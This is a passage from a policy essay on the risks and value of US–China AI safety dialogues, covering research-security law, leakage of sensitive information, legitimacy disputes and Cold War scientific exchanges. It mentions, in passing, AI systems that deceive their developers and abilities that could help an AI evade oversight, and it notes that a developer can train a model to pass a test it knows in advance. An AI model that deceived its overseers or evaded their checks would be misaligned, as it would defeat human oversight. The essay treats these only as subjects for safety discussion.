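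Congress has considered going much further. The SAFE Research Act, by the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, would have denied federal science grants to researchers affiliated with a "hostile foreign entity", a category that includes everything on the Section 1286 list. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-8* (2025), which contains the act's text, defines affiliation as any partnership, agreement, research or teaching relationship, "or similar transaction". The act would have required applicants to disclose five years of conferences and travel in China. Recipients would also have needed permission, for five years after a grant, to share unpublished results or "expertise" related to it with a hostile entity, which would have restricted conversation directly.

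It is less certain whether a scientist would have lost their grants for attending a dialogue. The disclosure clause lists conference participation together with "other" affiliations, which suggests that the drafters counted attending a conference as an affiliation. University of Washington's *FY26 NDAA conference bill is released* (2025) interprets the bill the same way. Zhang's *House Proposes Banning Federal Funds for Researchers with 'Hostile' Foreign Ties* (2025) reports that university associations complained of "enormously broad definitions" that would force them to cut ties with many foreign universities.

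The House passed the measure as part of its annual defence bill, but negotiators left it out of the final text in December 2025, according to AIP's FYI, a science-policy news service. In May 2026 Moolenaar introduced a narrower replacement in the House, the *Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act*, which would forbid the use of federal research awards for collaboration with listed entities or people associated with them. The bill defines collaboration as activity carried out under such an award, so it generally wouldn't cover a dialogue funded by a foundation, though it could cover a trip charged to a federal grant. In October 2026 Moolenaar was still urging Congress to pass it.

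### What export law covers

American export controls apply to knowledge as well as goods. Under the Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations, telling a foreign national something can count as an export if the information is needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. The rule applies both inside the United States and abroad. An American would need a licence to tell a Chinese guest about an unpublished process for making advanced chips.

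The regulations exempt published information and the results of fundamental research that scientists intend to publish. A presentation at a conference open to the interested public counts as publication. Views on how to regulate AI aren't controlled technology, so most of what people say at a dialogue needs no licence. But a closed meeting is not itself exempt, because revealing a secret to 30 people under a promise of confidentiality doesn't count as publishing it.

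Talks on military AI carry an additional legal risk. The State Department's arms regulations treat helping a foreigner design or improve a weapon as a "defense service", which can be restricted even if all the information is public. Scientists can safely explain American policy on autonomous weapons, but they could break the law by giving a Chinese engineer advice from a textbook on how to make a targeting system more reliable.

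These laws offer incomplete protection. An AI company's unpublished methods can be valuable to a rival even when sharing them requires no licence, and the rules depend on speakers recognising what they are giving away.

### How a safety discussion can give something away

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, has studied this problem in the most detail. Its paper *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) identifies two risks. The first is proliferation, the spread of knowledge about how to build AI systems with offensive or dual-use capabilities. The second is unintended capability disclosure, where participants reveal, against their government's wishes, how capable their country's systems are.

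Talks that stick to safety still risk proliferation, because some safety techniques also make AI more useful. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and developers use their preferences to train it. This makes the model easier to steer, but also more useful to a hacker or an army, because it follows instructions better. Interpretability research, which studies how models work internally, also seems to have helped researchers build models that handle longer texts.

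Participants may disclose information by accident, or deliberately in the hope of building trust. Listeners also draw conclusions from what a group chooses to discuss. If Americans keep returning to AI-designed biological weapons, their counterparts may conclude, correctly or not, that American models have become better at designing them. News that a company has begun testing for a particular danger can have the same effect. A rival could use such information to find weak points, direct its own investment or judge that it can act more boldly. Guest and Williams are less sure that disclosure would speed up an AI race, since the two formal models they cite give different results about when disclosure makes a race more dangerous.

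*International AI safety dialogues*, an earlier IAPS study (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), advises organisers to set rules against sharing technical specifics, invite people who will follow them, and keep to conceptual questions. It also suggests not dwelling on military uses, because discussing them encourages participants to think about competition. The Brookings–CISS dialogue can't follow that recommendation because military AI is its subject, but its focus on hypothetical crises fits the others well.

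Guest and Williams consider some topics lower-risk, including lessons from regulation, red lines, published safety research and ways to keep dangerous AI from third countries. They admit that many of these discussions would be more productive if participants could draw on unpublished findings, which the safeguards discourage. Their analysis also leaves out espionage against attendees. A careful agenda does not protect a guest's laptop or stop an intelligence officer from cultivating someone like Yeo.

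*Promising Topics for US-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025), by Saad Siddiqui and colleagues, compares more than 40 government and company documents from the two countries, in their original languages, to find risks and policies that both sides already emphasise. It finds considerable overlap on the transparency of algorithms and the reliability of systems. This method identifies subjects on which a conversation is likely to succeed, but doesn't establish that the conversation is safe. Both countries want reliable systems, for example, but a frank account of where an American military system fails would be very useful to the PLA.

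*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, by Ben Bucknall and colleagues (2025), examines whether joint research, which is riskier than talks, would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a partner the opportunity to do harm. It concludes that shared protocols and research on verification (ways to check that others are keeping their promises about AI) may be suitable. This supports the idea that experts should work on verification, provided the methods let an inspector check a promise without learning how the system works.

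### Four items on an agenda

Suppose that a dialogue has four items on its agenda and that one of the listeners reports to Chinese military intelligence.

A glossary like the one by Brookings and CISS would reveal almost nothing new, since the American definitions come from public documents. But the discussion might show where American experts find their own government's wording ambiguous, and Chinese diplomats could exploit that ambiguity in a later dispute.

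Talks about incident notification can reveal more, because discussing when to send a warning can show what American forces or companies are able to detect and how long they need to understand it. A hostile state could then keep an operation just below the threshold for a warning, or send false alarms to observe the response. Participants can reduce the risk by designing the message and the procedure without discussing how anyone would detect the incident. They can't keep the thresholds secret, because the AI incident channel will work only if both governments know when to use it.

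The risk of sharing test methods depends mostly on the details. Describing a published test is harmless. But a developer could use an unpublished test of how well a model plans cyberattacks to check whether each new version plans them better, and so to make the model more dangerous. The test may also contain tricks for drawing out abilities that a model doesn't normally show, and a developer who knows the questions can train a model to pass. Guest and Williams would share technical details of tests for abilities that could help an AI system evade oversight, but otherwise recommend discussing how to govern testing. American and Chinese officials may soon have to decide how much detail to share, since Bessent expects them to exchange test methods.

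A listener would gain most from the results of dangerous-capability tests on unreleased models. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos model, which came out in April 2026, caused high-level concern in both countries because it could carry out cyberattacks. If an Anthropic employee had described the model's test scores at a private meeting two months earlier, the listener would have learned before most defenders that such a capability was within reach and which kinds of software it threatened. Once the company had published the scores, hearing them at a meeting would have given the listener no new information. Scientists in a dialogue can therefore discuss published results freely, but they should leave unpublished ones to governments.

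### Intelligence in both directions

Supporters can reply that Western governments learn from the talks too. Chow reported that former senior US officials made this argument for the official AI dialogue in July 2026. Jeannette Chu, who once handled export controls at the US embassy in Beijing, said that talking is "how we get visibility into where China is going". Without it, in her view, the United States would be less able to understand or exploit China's vulnerabilities.

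The exchange probably favours the Americans on policy. China has published less about its policies on military AI, so a retired PLA officer may tell an American visitor things that no public document contains. But China probably gains more on technology, because American companies have the most capable models and so more technical knowledge that could leak.

Chu was also talking about government negotiations, where officials have instructions and security training that professors at a Track II meeting often lack. Guest and colleagues expect Chinese participants to have closer government ties than the Americans, which may limit what they can say and should affect how much weight a listener gives it. The American side may therefore hear a prepared position in exchange for an engineer's unguarded remark.

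A gain in intelligence also cannot make up for proliferation. If both countries learn how to build a more dangerous system, each may consider the trade fair while everyone else is less safe. Americans could also damage the talks by defending them as a way to find weaknesses to exploit, because Beijing would then have as much reason as Washington to keep its engineers at home.

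## Do the talks lend Beijing legitimacy, and what do earlier scientific exchanges show?

A dialogue that leaks no sensitive information can still help the Chinese government by improving Beijing's reputation or changing Western policy. Critics call this legitimization, but they use the word for three different charges, and evidence for one is often irrelevant to the others.

One charge against the talks is that meeting state-linked experts makes Beijing look responsible. Critics could support this with opinion polls, or with examples of Chinese state media using a meeting to deflect complaints about surveillance or the PLA. A second charge is that the talks carry Chinese positions into Western policy. To support this, critics would need to show that a Western politician adopted Beijing's position after a meeting and had no likelier source for it at home. A third charge is that hosts present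 people who work for the state as independent scholars, so listeners give their words too much weight. This charge is the easiest to check, by comparing how a host introduced a guest with the posts the guest holds.

### The Bletchley Park invitation

In November 2023 Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park and invited China. This was a meeting of governments and companies, not a Track II dialogue, but it provoked much the same argument. The timing was awkward because, as The Independent reported, news had just broken that a parliamentary researcher had been arrested on suspicion of spying for China. He insisted he was innocent, and prosecutors dropped the case in 2025. Sunak had also said earlier that the summit would be for "like-minded" countries.

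James Cleverly, the foreign secretary, argued that governments could not deal with the risks of AI effectively without China, according to CADE's *UK defends decision to invite China to upcoming AI safety summit*. City A.M.'s *UK minister* quotes the AI minister, Jonathan Berry, as saying that the summit would discuss safety, not technical advances that Britain would share only with allies.

Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor, asked him to reconsider the invitation. She wrote that China had a "fundamentally different attitude" to AI and that no reasonable person would expect it to keep to anything agreed at the summit. Other Conservatives also objected, as Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023) noted. *China has no place at the UK AI Safety Summit*, an investor's essay published by Air Street Press, argued that democracies had little to gain from including a hostile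 government with a record of subverting international institutions.

Sunak's government compromised by inviting China to only part of the summit. MR Online quotes Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, explaining that some sessions were for like-minded countries. Wu Zhaohui, China's vice-minister of science and technology, spoke on the first day but did not appear at public events on the second. Reuters (2023) reported that China said it had attended a ministerial meeting that second day, although Britain had not listed it among the participants. Britain therefore seems to have limited China's public role more than its attendance. It did leave China out of the summit's most practical result, an agreement between a smaller group of governments and leading AI companies that governments should help to test new models before release.

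China signed the Bletchley Declaration, along with the United States, the European Union and 26 other countries including Britain. The signatories warned that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, and promised to cooperate on understanding the risks. Sunak told reporters that the people who opposed the invitation and the people who thought China would never agree "were wrong". He was right about the second group, but China's signature didn't answer Truss. Her prediction is hard to test because the declaration is not binding and contains almost nothing that China could break.

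The independence charge does not hold for Wu, who spoke openly as a member of his government. The message charge has little support either. The South China Morning Post quotes Wu's call to share AI knowledge and release the technology as open source. That would suit a country facing American export controls, but the declaration does not call for either. It does mention the digital divide, a favourite subject of Chinese diplomats, but India, Brazil and Kenya also signed and have their own reasons to raise it.

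The objection that the talks improve Beijing's image is stronger. *How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier* (Singer, 2024) reports that Wu shared the opening stage with the American commerce secretary and that China's leaders have praised the summit repeatedly since. Their praise suggests that Beijing valued the invitation, but it can't show that anyone else now thinks better of Beijing.

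Singer thinks Sunak was right and that Britain should keep engaging China on a limited set of risks, such as bioterrorism and AI systems that deceive their developers. He reports that the Communist Party's main economic plan of 2024 called for oversight of AI safety, and that an official study guide, co-edited by Xi, linked the subject to national security. He recommends IDAIS's Venice proposals. But he would exclude subjects on which values conflict, such as China's rules on AI-generated content, and have British officials check any technical exchange for knowledge that could improve Chinese AI. Singer convenes Track II talks himself, so he has a stake in the argument. His evidence shows that Chinese leaders took up the subject after Bletchley, but not that they did so because of the summit.

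After the Bletchley summit, Britain kept diplomacy with China separate from practical work with allies. It co-hosted the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, where China took part but did not sign the ministers' statement. That November, Britain joined a network of government AI safety institutes that did not include China. In Paris in February 2025, China signed the summit declaration, while Britain and the United States refused. Attending Bletchley evidently did not commit Britain or China to the other's position.

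### Senator Sanders's panel

On 29 April 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders held a panel at the US Capitol on whether AI could threaten human survival. Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and David Krueger of the University of Montreal joined him. Xue Lan, a Tsinghua policy scholar who has signed several IDAIS statements, and Zeng Yi, dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, took part by video. The event lasted about 75 minutes and anyone could watch it live, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026). It therefore carried much less risk of leaks than a closed meeting, and critics focused on legitimacy.

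Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused Sanders of "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI", according to Responsible Statecraft's *Sanders urges cooperation with China to avert AI apocalypse*. He wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, told Fox News that he respected Sanders's concerns but that Americans should not "partner with foreign adversaries like the Chinese Communist Party" to discuss them.

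Rick Crawford, who chairs the House Intelligence Committee, went further and called Sanders "a threat to national security". Particle News, a news summary, connects the remark to the panel. But Crooks and Liars (2026), a blog hostile to Crawford, quotes him talking about Sanders's Cold War visit to the Soviet Union and his supposed communism. The quoted remarks don't identify any harm the panel could do.

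Sanders replied that if Trump could sit down with Xi, leading scientists from the two countries could meet too, according to Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026). In an interview on CNN's *The Source with Kaitlan Collins* (2026), he denied that he was asking China to run the American economy and pointed out that Ronald Reagan had negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev.

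The independence charge has some merit. Xue chairs an expert committee on AI governance backed by China's science ministry, and Zeng is also connected with it. Sanders introduced both men only by their academic institutions, according to the transcript in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*. Zeng told the audience that scientists must keep "a very independent role" and that all four speakers came from science and science policy. Xue mentioned the committee in passing, but *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026), from Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, omits this from its version of his answer. The committee posts were already public, since Fox News had reported them before the event. Sanders could have met the objection by adding a sentence about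 them to his introduction.

Xue called the idea of a US–China AI race an "inaccurate narrative", which is also what Beijing would like Americans to believe. He presented China's rules for generative AI as an example of flexible regulation but didn't mention that they require content to reflect "core socialist values", so viewers unfamiliar with the rules would have got a flattering picture of them. But Xue admitted that the Chinese system had weaknesses, and Zeng said that developers should stop work on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, because nobody knows how to make it safe. The Chinese government has not adopted that position.

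There is little sign that the guests changed Sanders's mind. He had already proposed a moratorium on new data centres in March. In *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*, issued twelve days after the panel, he called for a treaty to ban superintelligence. Tegmark is a leading American campaigner for such a ban, so he is a likelier influence on Sanders than the Chinese state. Critics should be more concerned that Sanders also wanted the two governments to let top scientists "share technical information", which goes beyond dialogue and raises the research-security problems of joint work.

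The panel gave Tsinghua something to publicise. Xue's institute told its readers that leading American and Chinese scholars had issued a "joint warning" on Capitol Hill. In the United States, however, much of the attention was hostile. A Washington Post editorial called Sanders's hopes for cooperation a dangerous fantasy, and Fox News focused on the guests' government connections. Without polling, nobody can tell whether viewers thought better of Beijing afterwards, but the coverage suggests that appearing in Washington can also draw attention to subjects a guest would rather not discuss.

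### Are official talks comparable?

About two weeks after the panel, Bessent announced that the "two AI superpowers are going to start talking", and in September he led the American side in the first official AI talks under Trump. This was broadly consistent with his earlier objection to foreigners shaping American rules. In May he had promised to use "US best practices, US values" and then "roll those out to the world", according to The Star's *Bessent to CNBC* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the Americans also kept chip controls out of the September talks. Sobolik could accept such talks too, since he wanted to keep China out of discussions about American matters such as child safety and jobs.

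Unlike officials, the professors on Sanders's panel could not make commitments, so the official talks don't prove that the panel was useful. Sanders's comparison with the official talks is a better answer to the objection that the panel lent Beijing legitimacy. Trump received Xi at the White House during a state visit, which surely gave Xi more prestige than a video link gave two academics. Anyone who opposes a panel because it honours Beijing therefore has a stronger reason to oppose a summit.

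Bessent's position also changed. In November, he spoke of exchanging test methods with China while warning Americans to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries, according to The Straits Times. Still, an exchange implies that American officials will listen to Chinese ideas about safety as well as present their own.

### Pugwash and Soviet control

American critics made similar charges during the Cold War against the Pugwash conferences, private meetings of scientists on nuclear weapons. Twenty-two scientists, including Soviets and Americans, attended the first conference in the Canadian village of Pugwash in July 1957. It followed a manifesto by Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein that urged scientists to meet and assess the danger of nuclear war.

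The Soviet Academy of Sciences selected the Soviet delegates, the Communist Party approved them, and they reported to the authorities when they got home. Alexander Topchiev, who led the first group, was a chemist and one of the Academy's top administrators. In 1961 the US Senate's Internal Security Subcommittee published a staff analysis that portrayed the conferences as an instrument of Soviet policy and propaganda. The subcommittee was largely right about who controlled the delegates, but it underestimated how much the conferences could also influence the Soviet side.

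The political scientist Matthew Evangelista documented this in *Unarmed Forces* (1999), using Soviet archives and interviews. One of his cases is the nuclear test ban, where the main dispute by 1962 was over inspections. The Americans wanted to visit Soviet territory to check whether a tremor had been an earthquake or an underground test, but the Soviet government regarded such visits as espionage. At a Pugwash conference in London that September, American and Soviet scientists proposed sealed, automatic seismic stations, which would record tremors without foreign staff. In December the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered President Kennedy three such stations and two or three inspections a year.

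In this case, an idea passed from a private meeting to a head of government within months, which is more than the public record shows for the Brookings–CISS dialogue and the Lima statement. But the idea had limited effect on the treaty. The two governments couldn't agree on the number of inspections, and in 1963 they banned tests everywhere except underground, where inspections would have been needed. Informal conversation had also done some damage. Khrushchev complained that Americans had led his side to believe three inspections would be enough.

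Evangelista's other main example is the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which limited defences against nuclear missiles. American scientists argued at Pugwash in 1964 that such defences would worsen the arms race, because each side would build more missiles to overwhelm the other's defences. Most of their Soviet colleagues disagreed, and in 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, still considered it absurd to object to defensive weapons. Over several years of meetings, some senior Soviet scientists came to accept the American argument and made the case to officials at home.

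Soviet leaders also had reason to bargain because the defences around Moscow performed poorly and the United States had a programme of its own. Pugwash probably didn't cause the treaty by itself, but it gave them a reason to regard a limit on defences as sensible rather than as an American trick.

Evangelista also explains why state ties can be useful. In a centralised system, outsiders struggle to reach decision-makers, but a scientist the leadership trusts can have a large effect. The same may be true of Xue and Fu Ying. A Chinese guest with no government connections would satisfy the critics but would be much less likely to change Chinese policy. Hosts should still tell the audience about a guest's government connections.

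### The nuclear laboratory exchange

The US–China laboratory exchange of the 1990s is a closer precedent for contact with the military, because it involved the designers of China's nuclear weapons. From 1994, the American laboratories Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia built up contacts with the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which develops the country's warheads, and with other nuclear institutes. The two sides worked on verifying arms control and protecting nuclear material from theft, and in 1998 they demonstrated methods of guarding and accounting for such material at an institute near Beijing. Unlike Pugwash, the exchange involved hands-on technical cooperation and had the US government's approval.

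The exchange ended after Congress restricted foreign visitors to the laboratories amid a spy scandal. In May 1999 a House select committee under Christopher Cox published a report alleging that China had stolen design information on America's most advanced warheads and warning that scientific visits gave it opportunities to collect more. Relations were already poor because American aircraft had bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade earlier that month.

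The exchange could not have caused the best-known loss in the Cox Report, that of information about the W-88, a warhead for submarine missiles. A Chinese document dated 1988 already contained such information, six years before the exchange began. Scholars at Stanford University also criticised the report for factual errors and unsupported conclusions. US intelligence agencies were more cautious. In their damage assessment, they concluded that espionage had probably helped China develop weapons faster, but that China had also learned from contact with foreign scientists, from publications and from its own research. They couldn't determine how much each source had contributed.

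Critics do have one clear case of a leak through scientific contact. Peter Lee, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, admitted in 1997 that he had given Chinese scientists classified information about laser fusion. He did so in a Beijing hotel room in 1985, also before the exchange began. His case shows that a scientist can give away secrets on an ordinary academic visit and that investigators may take more than a decade to prove it, so the lack of known leaks from seven years of AI dialogues is less reassuring.

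When the exchange ended, the two countries also lost a channel for working on the security of nuclear material, which both wanted to keep from terrorists. They later resumed cooperation in a different form, and in 2016 they opened a nuclear security training centre in Beijing. The project was easier to justify because it focused on protecting materials and had little to do with weapon design.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

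These cases are politically similar to the AI dialogues. In both, scientists from a one-party state take part with official permission, and each side fears an accident or terrorists obtaining a weapon. But the technology differs in ways that make AI talks harder.

Many American scientists at Pugwash had worked on nuclear weapons or advised the government, so they understood the systems they discussed. Private companies lead in AI, so a professor who attends an AI dialogue today may know little about their unreleased models. Company researchers know more, but they cannot speak for their governments. Governments would also have to persuade or compel the companies to follow whatever the experts recommend.

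Software is also easy to copy. A country that stole a warhead design still needed plutonium, factories and years of work before it had a weapon. Someone who steals the file containing a trained AI model can use it as soon as they have suitable computers. A verbal hint about a training method is less dangerous than the file, but a company with enough chips can try it within days. A leak from an AI meeting could therefore do harm much faster than most leaks from Pugwash. But AI researchers publish far more of their work than weapons designers did, so they can discuss a great deal without revealing anything new.

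Limits on AI are also harder to verify. The United States checked compliance with the ABM Treaty by photographing large radars and missile launchers from satellites. Satellites can photograph large data centres too, but the images don't show whether the computers inside are training a dangerous model or serving ordinary customers. A government could also secretly keep a copy of a model it had promised to delete.

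The slow pace of scientific exchanges is another problem. The argument about missile defence took about eight years to get from a Pugwash meeting to a treaty. Xue told Sanders's panel that AI changes much faster than the rules for it. A similar delay would leave negotiators with an agreement about obsolete systems.

The most encouraging precedent for work on verification dates from 1986, when the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences set up seismometers around the main Soviet nuclear test site in Kazakhstan. The project showed that foreign scientists could monitor a test site from inside the country without learning how the weapons worked. Seismologists had already studied underground explosions for decades, but AI experts would still have to develop most of the equivalent tools before they could offer them to governments.
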